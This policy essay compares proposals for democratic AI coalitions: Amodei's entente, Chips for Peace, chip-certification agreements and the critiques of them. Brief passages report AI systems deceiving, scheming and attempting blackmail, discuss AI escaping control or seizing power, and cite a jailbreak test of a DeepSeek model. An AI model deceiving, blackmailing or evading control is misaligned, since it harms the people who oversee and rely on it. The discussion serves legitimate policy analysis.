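# The Carrot and the Stick in Entente Strategies for Advanced AI

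## What an entente strategy offers, and to whom

An entente strategy is a plan for a coalition of democracies to lead in powerful artificial intelligence, deny it to adversaries and share its benefits with states that support the coalition. In diplomacy, an entente is an understanding between governments that is looser than an alliance, such as the one Britain and France reached in 1904. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought the word into the public debate about AI in October 2024 with an essay on the good that AI might do. He called the coalition's military superiority "the stick" and the benefits it would distribute "the carrot".

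Most of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) concerns medicine, mental health and poverty. The entente appears only in the fourth of its five sections, on peace and governance, where Amodei is much more worried. He expects AI to advance human health almost automatically, but he sees no comparable reason for it to favour democracy. Autocrats rely on surveillance and propaganda, and AI improves both. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, partly so that autocracies cannot overpower them and partly to prevent abuses within autocracies. By "powerful AI" he means "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", that is, large numbers of running systems with expert-level ability in science and engineering.

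### Seven steps in three sentences

Amodei calls the plan his "current guess". The coalition first secures its own supply chain, meaning the mines, factories and firms needed to make AI chips. It trains larger models on more chips, sooner than anyone else, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This should give the coalition a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", which it uses to achieve robust military superiority. At the same time, it offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei likens this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries join, the adversaries have fewer allies. Eventually they too do better by giving up competition with the democracies, since they then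 receive all the benefits and avoid a fight with a stronger opponent.

He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. He adds that this will be very difficult and will take "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick".

The plan depends on turning an advantage that may be temporary into a lasting one, and Amodei writes only that democracies "may be able to parlay" the first into the second. He expects powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, which could sustain a lead, but he predicts in a footnote that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because things other than intelligence become the bottleneck. On his own assumptions, then, the lead would probably last only if the rival stopped competing, and that depends heavily on the carrot.

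Max Tegmark (2024), who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, made an early objection to "scaling quickly" in *The Hopium Wars*. He reads the phrase as code for a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. He thinks both sides would lose such a race because they would build AGI before anyone knew how to control it. His reading of the goal seems fair, since Amodei avoids the term AGI mainly because he finds it imprecise. The two men disagree about whether developers can keep control. Tegmark also raises, and then sets aside, the suspicion that arguments for speed suit companies that want to escape regulation. Amodei does run one of the companies that would supply the carrot, which may bias his description of its size.

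Speed is also one reason to form a coalition. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the cost of building data centres. In its model, a one-year delay costs an American facility more than doubling its electricity price would. Moderate tariffs on servers cost about a third as much as the delay, and losing typical state tax incentives costs about 60 percent as much. Servers make up most of the bill and cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour hardly matters. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition could pool sites, power generation, capital and industrial strengths. This is plausible, but the model examines what countries can do individually, so it does not test the gains from pooling.

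### Where the name comes from

Amodei credits the phrase "entente strategy" to RAND, an American research institute with long ties to the US military. He writes in a footnote that it is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that lays out roughly the strategy he describes, but he does not say there whether RAND's version included a carrot. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title. Tegmark nonetheless attributes the strategy to Amodei and RAND together.

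RAND's president, Jason Matheny, did co-write a similar essay two months later. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urges the United States and its partners to prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. Its publisher, the Hoover Institution at Stanford, describes three circles of cooperation in the agenda: the core partners in defence, the producers of AI, and a wider community worried about the risks. The circles resemble Amodei's widening group of countries, but states would join them because of a shared danger, whereas Amodei would attract states by offering a share of the gains. Nothing identifies this essay as the paper in Amodei's footnote.

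Other RAND publications address parts of this subject. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* examines eight scenarios for the long-run balance of power, though it studies outcomes more than it proposes a plan. *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) argues for the value of allies that control key inputs to AI and have their own ties to third countries. The coalition idea is older. *An Alliance Centered Approach to AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called for allies to defend together against "digital authoritarianism" soon after the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI.

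Offering autocracies the benefits of AI in exchange for peace seems to have been new in October 2024. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed the essay and knew of no earlier publication that proposed such an exchange. This is one political analyst's recollection, not a literature search, but it fits the rest of the record.

### Why denial looks possible

A coalition can withhold only what others cannot readily make for themselves, which excludes most software. Advanced AI is an exception as long as it depends on enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, acknowledges that this dependence is an assumption. It rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models perform reliably better when trained with more computing power and data. If the pattern holds, anyone at the frontier needs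 huge, visible and expensive data centres and a regular supply of the newest chips. Belfield thinks international governance of frontier AI could then concentrate on five to ten companies.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the leading ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and South Korean firms supply much of the specialised memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A state with money and good engineers but no access to these firms has to reproduce several industries at once.

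The coalition's main tool for keeping it in that position is the export control, a legal requirement to get government permission before providing goods, software or access to foreigners. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip applies for a licence, which the government can grant, refuse or attach conditions to. Access is included because a foreign firm can rent time on a chip in somebody else's data centre instead of owning one. Smugglers evade controls, and a determined state can eventually build its own industry, which is presumably why Amodei writes of "blocking or delaying".

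No single government issues all the relevant licences, so a US refusal achieves less if another government grants approval. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding framework for securing AI, chip and critical mineral supply chains. AFP's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025) lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as the partners. In remarks that Asia Times reprinted, the US official Jacob Helberg said members would cooperate on aligning export controls and foreign investment screening, and on securing choke points in the supply chain. This is recognisably the first step of Amodei's plan, but Helberg was describing an economic security bloc, and those remarks don't mention sharing AI's benefits with outsiders.

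Denial also harms the countries that practise it. In the RAND study *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) considers the controls on ASML's sales to China necessary, but warns that they reduce the revenue that funds research benefiting American AI hardware. If kept up for long enough, such controls could erode some of the lead they are meant to protect.

A coalition might withhold models as well as chips. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer who keeps the file private and sells access over the internet can cut a customer off at any time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so nobody can withdraw access later. Each strong open-weight release therefore leaves the coalition with less to withhold. It also improves a hesitant state's outside option, which is what the state can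 get if it refuses the coalition's offer, although the state still needs chips to run the model. Zelikow and colleagues see special risks in powerful open-weight models and want governments to be able to evaluate the dangers themselves before anyone deploys the models.

### Members, courted states and rivals

Amodei does not name the coalition's members. Corr suggests the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan, with Taiwan and South Korea closely involved because of their chip industries. He wants the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force within months. Members would get protection and a place on the winning side. Amodei leaves open whether they would also get security-critical AI, meaning systems whose abilities could decide military, cyber or biological contests. The United States could plausibly keep the best of these systems to itself.

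In return, members would give up sales and some freedom of action. *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (Harold, 2025) recommends that South Korea and the United States block Chinese AI firms from their markets, restrict or cut off China's access to advanced AI inputs, and tighten security at universities and laboratories. That is a lot to ask of South Korea, which trades heavily with China. Nobody threatens the members in Amodei's account, but they would come to rely on chips and models that one member largely controls. Giambertoni calls European doubts about such dependence "neither irrational nor hostile". Members also have leverage, since Japan or the Netherlands can withhold inputs too.

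The courted states are those that neither lead the coalition nor are its main rival, and whose support both sides seek. Many belong to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, which differ widely in their interests. The carrot promised to them is large. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health gains from AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He also hopes for a second Green Revolution in farming and cheaper ways to limit climate change. He is less confident about economic growth. His "dream scenario" is 20 percent a year, half of it from AI-guided economic policy and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 would grow to roughly $5,000 after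 five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure comes close to China's income of about $13,000, and only if population growth is left out. At 10 percent a year, which several East Asian economies achieved in their best decades, income would reach about $5,200 after ten years.

The essay is vague about what these states must do in return. They are to support the coalition's "strategy to promote democracy", which might mean votes in international bodies, enforcement of chip controls, refusal of Chinese systems or reform at home. A Gulf monarchy and an African democracy would weigh those demands very differently. Amodei points the stick at adversaries, so the threat to a courted state is mainly exclusion. That threat is in tension with the section on poverty, where he writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" for AI to enrich the developed world while doing little for the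 rest. Someone who believes that would be uncomfortable withholding a malaria vaccine from a government that declines to sign up. Some of the gains would be hard to withhold anyway, since, as Amodei observes, mobile phones spread across sub-Saharan Africa through the market, without needing philanthropy.

For the rival, in practice China, the eventual offer is the same set of benefits plus relief from a contest it would expect to lose. In return, it must "give up competing with democracies". In Corr's more concrete diplomatic version, China receives AI-enhanced civilian goods and services if it ends its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. This demand differs somewhat from Amodei's, because China could leave Taiwan alone and still build frontier AI, or abandon frontier AI and still press Taiwan.

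The stick against rivals also goes beyond military force. Amodei wants democracies to provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block or monitor. He imagines everyone carrying in their pocket an AI version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. Corr would bargain for peace first and then defeat the censorship, so that Chinese citizens could build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. A ruling party that read both Amodei and Corr would conclude that the bargain secures its country's prosperity and safety from attack but leaves its own hold on power vulnerable. Corr thinks autocracies might even lift their censorship voluntarily because the prize is so great, but he gives no other reason.

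The strategy depends on four questions that Amodei's three sentences leave open. Can the coalition separate the benefits from the power, when a model capable enough to run a vaccination campaign or advise a finance ministry may also help military planners? Will it keep its promise once it has military superiority and no longer needs anyone's support? Which of the states it courts will join, given that some can buy or download what they want elsewhere? And will the rival give in while it is behind, or put everything it has into catching up?

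## The case for a democratic coalition that leads and shares

Amodei gives the fullest defence of the coalition in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks powerful AI will probably arrive if the scaling laws hold for another year or two, and he rejects the common view of AI as a product to spread through trade policy. He argues that AI "resets the whole game board" as nuclear weapons did, and perhaps more so.

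### Why democracies should lead

Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of any nation's military and economic power. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses whose government assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. A country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

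Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, illustrates the risk it sees in a Chinese lead with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the Firefox browser's developers used the model to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their monthly average in 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure.

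Cyberattacks are the best evidence for the military argument because they need little besides skill and computing power. Drones are a harder case because, although ten million simulated engineers might design a superb one very quickly, a country would still have to build it in large numbers. The argument also depends on the length of the lead. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thinks tighter controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is still shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison, although each month of lead would matter more if progress accelerates as Anthropic expects.

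The second danger is that AI could make an autocracy permanent. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and shoot other people, and those people sometimes refuse. Anthropic thinks powerful AI may remove this dependence. Amodei gives the example of an automated drone army obeying an unlawful order that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. Voters and courts may still be able to correct a democracy that leads in AI and behaves badly, but perhaps nobody could correct a dictatorship with automated police. Someone who accepts this reasoning can think permanent tyranny fairly unlikely and still be willing to sacrifice a lot to prevent it.

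Amodei does not assume that democracies will use AI safely. In January 2026 he demanded that they use it only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. In June he proposed specific safeguards for the United States. Congress would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and stop agencies from buying bulk personal data collected by companies. Anyone facing government action would have a right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the one the government uses in the case.

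A lead might also leave more time for safety. Anthropic argues that when Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

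Those figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies would use a longer lead to be careful. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that in September 2026 Amodei urged the industry to slow down because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, setting aside what *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes as years of feuds and competition. Rivalry among the leading companies also pressures them to hurry, and a bigger lead over China would not remove that pressure.

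*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, likens Anthropic's policy papers and Amodei's essays to religious dogma, unquestioned and closed to contrary evidence. That seems too harsh on chips, where Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The criticism is fairer on whether repression would be permanent. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications to repress people on a scale that human agents could not manage alone. This is good evidence that technology extends repression, but it can't show that the repression would last forever.

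These arguments concern who should lead. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives clearer reasons for sharing. O'Keefe, who had previously worked at OpenAI, expects AI to have strong winner-take-all tendencies, so the first countries to develop it could take an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up. He considers it a moral imperative to use those gains to lift the whole world economy. He also thinks generosity would serve American security, since a credible plan for shared prosperity would compete with the development programmes China offers the Global South.

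### Amodei's six principles

The coalition Amodei proposed in 2026 has six principles. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would align their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks so that companies face compatible standards, and their police and intelligence agencies would work together against misuse. They would spread AI's benefits through trade and regulatory policy, for example by harmonising drug approvals so that new medicines reach patients sooner. They would use AI to defend one another and would protect one another from adversaries' AI. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression. They would also coordinate economic support if AI destroys jobs, because employment crises can spread across borders.

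Mutual defence partly settles whether members would receive security-critical AI, which Amodei left open in 2024. He now wants members to ensure collectively that they have enough cyberdefences, AI-powered drones and classified computing capacity, and to share intelligence gathered using AI. They would therefore get at least the products of such systems, though it is still unclear whether they would get the models.

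In 2026 Amodei writes less about benefits for outsiders than he did in 2024. He discussed poor countries at length in the 2024 essay, but now writes mainly of spreading economic benefits "within the coalition", adding that coordinated deployment could help bring them to developing countries. A state the coalition wants to recruit would now get these benefits mainly by joining.

Joining, however, has become easier for governments that are not liberal democracies. Under the 2024 proposal, they were expected to support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, which a monarch could reasonably see as a threat. The new coalition would start with ideologically aligned democracies and then welcome less aligned countries that are "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Members would coordinate as sovereign states, with full authority over their own affairs.

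The standards would still heavily constrain those affairs. A monarchy that joined could remain a monarchy, but it would have to give up automated surveillance of its critics, which may be the use of AI that interests it most. "Full authority" therefore seems to mean that no state has to join and that no central body can overrule a member. On a strict reading, the United States, the coalition's likely leader, would not yet meet the standards Amodei proposes, because its agencies can still buy bulk personal data.

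The ending has also changed. In 2024 it was a bargain with the rival. Amodei now hopes that the entire world will eventually join the coalition, but says that either way it would put democracies in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes this as Cold War logic, with like-minded democracies separating themselves from autocracies. That description fits the export controls well, but it overlooks how willing Amodei has become to include other kinds of governments.

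He took the idea to the G7 summit in France the same month. At a closed-door lunch on 17 June, he told leaders they should cooperate on structured access to frontier models, meaning access under set conditions, and on a trade in chips and components that excludes China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a US-led coalition. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada reacted favourably but that the lunch produced no binding commitments. President Trump and his officials discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Standards are the easy part of the plan for Washington, since it can lead on them without sharing chips or models.

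### How Chips for Peace would work

O'Keefe published *Chips for Peace* three months before Amodei's first essay and explained in more detail how a coalition would work. He starts from the possibility that future AI could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its operators' control. A government can regulate against these dangers at home, but other states may loosen their rules to attract capital and talent. O'Keefe therefore proposes that members commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and keeping high-risk systems away from non-members.

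The safety rules would be narrow. Developers would test each frontier model for specific dangerous capabilities before deploying it. If the tests found nothing that contributes to large-scale risks, national law alone would govern the model. If they found something that does, common rules would determine whether and how the developer could release it. Governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to identify the developers who need supervision, which would leave most AI companies alone.

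The states that stand to gain most from AI would have to fund benefit-sharing programmes for other members, especially those in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for local experts, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the beginning. He acknowledges that some in the Global South think earlier programmes of this kind, such as the one run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), fell short of their aims.

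To keep dangerous systems from non-members, the coalition would require developers to protect model weights from theft and would coordinate export controls. It might also build mechanisms into exported chips to prevent certain risky uses. O'Keefe says the arrangement could at first resemble COCOM, the committee Western governments used to coordinate export controls during the Cold War. Later it could cover large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of models known to be dangerous.

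The commitments support one another. Suppose a middle-income country wants to attract AI companies with lax rules. If the coalition only regulated its own members, this country would benefit from staying out. Export controls remove that advantage, because companies that moved there could not get enough chips. But controls alone would give the country a strong reason to look for chips elsewhere or help a rival make them. Benefit-sharing gives it a reason to accept the rules and help enforce the controls. The safety rules mean that the systems members share have passed common tests. They probably also make it easier to defend denying chips to other countries, since the states doing so have accepted limits on their own companies.

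O'Keefe does not expect governments to let an international regulator run their AI industries, so members would instead negotiate standards in an intergovernmental organisation and write them into their own laws. Experts from the organisation would inspect members, as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities. Members would also assess one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force for its rules against money laundering. To back up both methods, powerful members would use their own intelligence services, police and diplomats to find violations and press for corrections. A state that still failed to comply would risk expulsion, which would end its access to frontier hardware and software.

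That penalty would frighten a state that buys its chips much more than one that controls their supply. O'Keefe sees part of the problem and suggests procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but he doesn't say what those procedures would be.

He acknowledges other gaps. Nobody yet knows how to verify what a data centre is doing without imposing burdens that states and their citizens would reject. Earlier arms control bodies have struggled to get enough funding. Chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them does more unintended harm. Recipients might also leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights they had received, so the benefits have to be generous but hard to keep after leaving.

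The most serious gap concerns governments. O'Keefe thinks his plan probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and their governments regulate them in good faith. He worries that states will build the systems themselves, or go easy on favoured companies, for national security reasons. If Amodei is right that AI will be the dominant source of military power, we should expect this. So the stronger the military argument for a coalition, the less its members can rely on one another's domestic regulation.

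O'Keefe also leaves open whether non-democracies may join. Democratic allies in Asia and Europe would form the core because they can cut others off from the chip supply chain. He would open membership to most states that accept the whole package. He does not exclude China, writing that if its efforts to build an independent chip industry succeed, the agreement would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted".

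### Certified regulation as the price of chips

Under O'Keefe's plan, a state loses its chips at the end of a long process, while Belfield would make access to chips conditional from the start. An International AI Agency would develop safety and security standards, monitor states' compliance, and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without certified regulation. A state that failed could fix its rules and ask for reassessment.

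Belfield gives two reasons why this could work. Advanced chips go out of date within years or even months, so a state can't stockpile them before breaking the rules. The restriction would also be narrow, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips are this advanced. A state that failed certification could still buy phones, cars and ordinary computers, but its companies would soon fall behind at the frontier.

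Enforcement would develop in stages. The chip-making states would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record every transfer in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough at first. Auditors would then check samples of chips in person, and the last recorded holder of any missing chip would be responsible for it. Later chips could enforce some rules themselves. One method sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply, which takes a few microseconds longer if the chip is in China when it should be in Europe. Another limits how fast chips can exchange data, so that a buyer can't combine them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

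The design would cause friction with some of the states the coalition most wants to attract. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that lack effective regulation of frontier AI and might resent the limits. He defends the plan against the charge that it is hostile to China by pointing out that existing controls shut China out entirely, while his agreement at least provides a path back. That path looks narrow, since he also thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China.

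All of this depends on chips staying scarce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computing power that dangerous abilities require. Chip controls then only delay the spread of those abilities, and open-weight models have already made considerable power to do harm widely available. The paper proposes an "economic entente" of democracies that would require developers to meet verifiable safety standards to sell in their markets, where the richest customers are, and would block uncertified AI services at a digital border. This incentive would still work if chips became widespread, but only on developers who want to sell, not on an army or a secret police force that builds AI for its own use.

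### Benefits as payment

How much a coalition should share depends on what it wants in return. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post signed only with that name, treats benefits as one side's offer in a trade that leaves both sides better off. The precedent is the Marshall Plan, through which American aid helped Western Europe recover after 1945 while strengthening US alliances and creating markets for American goods. The benefits could be money, monitored access to AI models, help with national security, or a role in important US decisions about AI.

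One reason to share AI is to recruit states to a coalition for safe AI, much as O'Keefe proposes. For example, the United States could give allies monitored access to advanced models that it withholds from the public, and in return they would take steps at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading.

The other use is to protect an American lead. Allies that supply essential inputs, such as Taiwan, would get money and protection in return for secure supplies and stronger export controls. Competitors might receive AI that is useful mainly for defence, and in exchange would stop certain high-risk projects and not steal model weights. The United States could then use the time its lead provides for safety research, testing and careful decisions about where to deploy the technology. This gives the lead a clearer purpose than Amodei's 2024 essay did. A competitor would also have to trust that the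 United States will slow down.

michel sees how both uses could go wrong. A state that expects payment for slowing its AI programme has a reason to speed it up first and so raise its price. Large offers might also convince other governments that AI is the decisive technology of the future, and so intensify the race. And the US project might simply build new models faster than its safety work can keep up, in which case the allies would have helped to finance the danger they hoped to avoid.

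### What each design buys

The designs share most of their parts but combine them for different ends.

| Design | Who may join | What is given | What is asked | Who decides | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2026 | Democracies first, then less aligned states that meet the standards | Chips, economic benefits, mutual defence | Denial of chips to adversaries, safety rules, no AI-powered repression | Sovereign states in coordination, with no stated voting rule | Not stated; presumably loss of membership benefits |
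| O'Keefe, Chips for Peace | Most states that accept all three commitments; the place of non-democracies is open | Model access, computing capacity, training, cash | Safety regulation, benefit-sharing, nonproliferation | Members negotiate standards and put them into national law | Pressure, then possible expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software |
| Belfield, Secure Chips Agreement | States with certified regulation | Imports of advanced chips, help with access to AI | Compliance with the agency's standards, tracking of chips | The agency monitors; chip-exporting states enforce | No advanced chips until it complies again |
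| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Democracies form the core; outside companies can seek certification | Access to the largest markets | Verifiable safety | The coalition of market states | Its uncertified services stay out |
| michel, recruiting for safety | States willing to join a safety coalition | Money, monitored AI access, security help, a voice | Safe development, no spread of weaponised AI | Mainly the United States | Penalties agreed in advance, such as sanctions |
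| michel, protecting a lead | Allies and competitors, each on separate terms | Money, protection, defensive AI | Supplies and export controls from allies; restraint from competitors | Mainly the United States | Penalties agreed in advance, such as sanctions |

These designs use benefits to secure support for democratic or American leadership, compliance with safety rules, or both. Amodei's 2024 plan clearly sought support, as does michel's plan to protect a lead. The proposals from O'Keefe and Belfield mainly seek compliance, as do the economic entente and michel's safety coalition. Amodei's 2026 plan seeks both.

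The difference matters most for undemocratic states with good safety records and democracies with poor ones. Belfield would let a Gulf monarchy with secure data centres, rigorous testing and no free elections import chips. In 2024 Amodei would have asked it to support the promotion of democracy, and in 2026 he would admit it if it also gave up AI-powered repression. A democracy with careless laboratories would be a natural ally in a contest with China, yet Belfield would deny it chips until its safety practices improved.

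Where inspectors can check compliance with safety rules, it is probably better to reward that than support for the coalition. Auditors can count chips and test models, but a government can profess support and still sell its neighbours whatever they ask for. Safety rules also allow China to take part, at least on paper, whereas no reward would persuade China to support a lead whose purpose is to stay ahead of China. But safety rules alone do not address Amodei's fear of permanent autocracy, because a dictatorship could pass every test for biological and cyber risk and still use its AI system to watch its citizens.

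Both kinds of design also create a hierarchy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that plans built around a club of technologically advanced states risk deepening global stratification, a complaint critics have long made about the nuclear regime. Publishing a safety standard eases this somewhat, because excluded states can see what they must do to join. But they have no say in the standard unless, as O'Keefe proposes, future recipients help write it.

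The United States is the coalition's strongest member and the hardest to discipline, but Belfield thinks its allies have some leverage. If it shut them out of a joint project to build frontier AI, they could start their own, combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian talent, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this very much second-best, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China.

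## The case for joint control, and the case for selling widely

The coalition has two groups of critics. Some think advanced AI is too dangerous for any bloc to race towards, and want the United States and China, or all states, to control it jointly. Others think the coalition would withhold products that American companies should be selling, and want US chips and models in every country that will buy them.

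### A race with no winner

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark opposes the entente. He argues that if the United States and its allies race to AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety to finish first. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. An uncontrolled system that matches people at every cognitive task would take power from the government that built it as well as from that government's enemies. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes.

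The argument depends mostly on the third step. By 2024, forecasts of the time to AGI had shrunk from decades to a few years, and Tegmark saw no matching progress on control. In his view, companies had mostly trained their models not to say bad things, rather than training them not to want bad things. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner's system to be under control, and so would have reason to share its plan.

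Amodei concedes a good deal of this in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that AI systems have deceived, schemed and attempted blackmail, and that training them is more an art than a science. But he rejects the claim that training inevitably produces systems that seek power. He argues that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text and don't pursue one goal single-mindedly. He thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act decisively and carefully. Neither man can prove his forecast, since Tegmark infers failure from the lack of a plan and Amodei relies heavily on the behaviour of models weaker than the ones that worry him.

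Tegmark wants governments to stop the race to AGI but keep "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He thinks tool AI can deliver almost everything people now want from AI, including new medicines, fewer road deaths and cleaner energy. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and the standards would be numerical where the danger is great. Regulators approve a jet engine only if its failure rate is below 0.0001 percent per hour, and Tegmark wants AGI developers to offer a quantitative guarantee too. AGI would be delayed until they can, for a couple of decades if necessary. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonise them and jointly strong-arm the rest of the world into following.

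If Tegmark is right about tool AI, most of the medical and economic benefits would arrive without AGI, so nobody would need military superiority to offer the carrot. But his plan, like others built on safety rules alone, does little to prevent the permanent autocracy that Amodei fears. It could even allow drone armies, since Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders do not want to lose control of it. Amodei thinks that even a stable balance between several AI powers would leave each one free to repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with.

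A commenter on Tegmark's post puts rough numbers on the disagreement. The commenter says Amodei estimates a 5 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe from AI, and guesses that he sees a 50 to 75 percent chance of near-permanent authoritarianism if nobody intervenes. If that guess is roughly right, Amodei can take loss of control very seriously and still prefer to race, while someone who reversed the two estimates would side with Tegmark.

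### The trap in the argument for racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a conclusion close to Tegmark's without claiming that control is likely to fail. They discuss artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They grant the advocates of a race two assumptions and work out what else follows from them. The first is that ASI gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival.

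One consequence is a danger of war. A rival that understood the stakes would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack or sabotage it before it was complete. The leader could avoid this if the rival had not realised what ASI would mean, but then there would be no race. The leader could also try to keep the project secret, though enormous data centres are hard to hide. The rival might instead hold off because it expected to win, but a race that close would leave no time for caution.

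Control would also be harder under these assumptions. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or step in, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI abilities to improve extremely fast. Such rapid improvement would leave developers the least time to devise new safeguards. Even if the safeguards worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

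The point about speed matters for Amodei's plan. In 2024 he expected bottlenecks to limit how much AI would accelerate its own development. By January 2026, he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself, and he worried about a "runaway advantage" for whoever leads. Faster self-improvement would make it more plausible that a temporary lead could become a lasting one, as his strategy requires, but it would also make the lead more dangerous to use.

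Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. Inspections could therefore miss many violations and both sides could still have reason to hold back.

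The result depends on the payoff for racing alone. If it is raised from 2 to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. An advocate of the entente would probably make this change. If democracies can keep control of what they build, and if their lead prevents permanent tyranny, winning alone could well be better than a standoff with a repressive rival. Chinese leaders may feel the same about their own victory. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for choosing a low number, but in doing so they assume much of what the two camps dispute.

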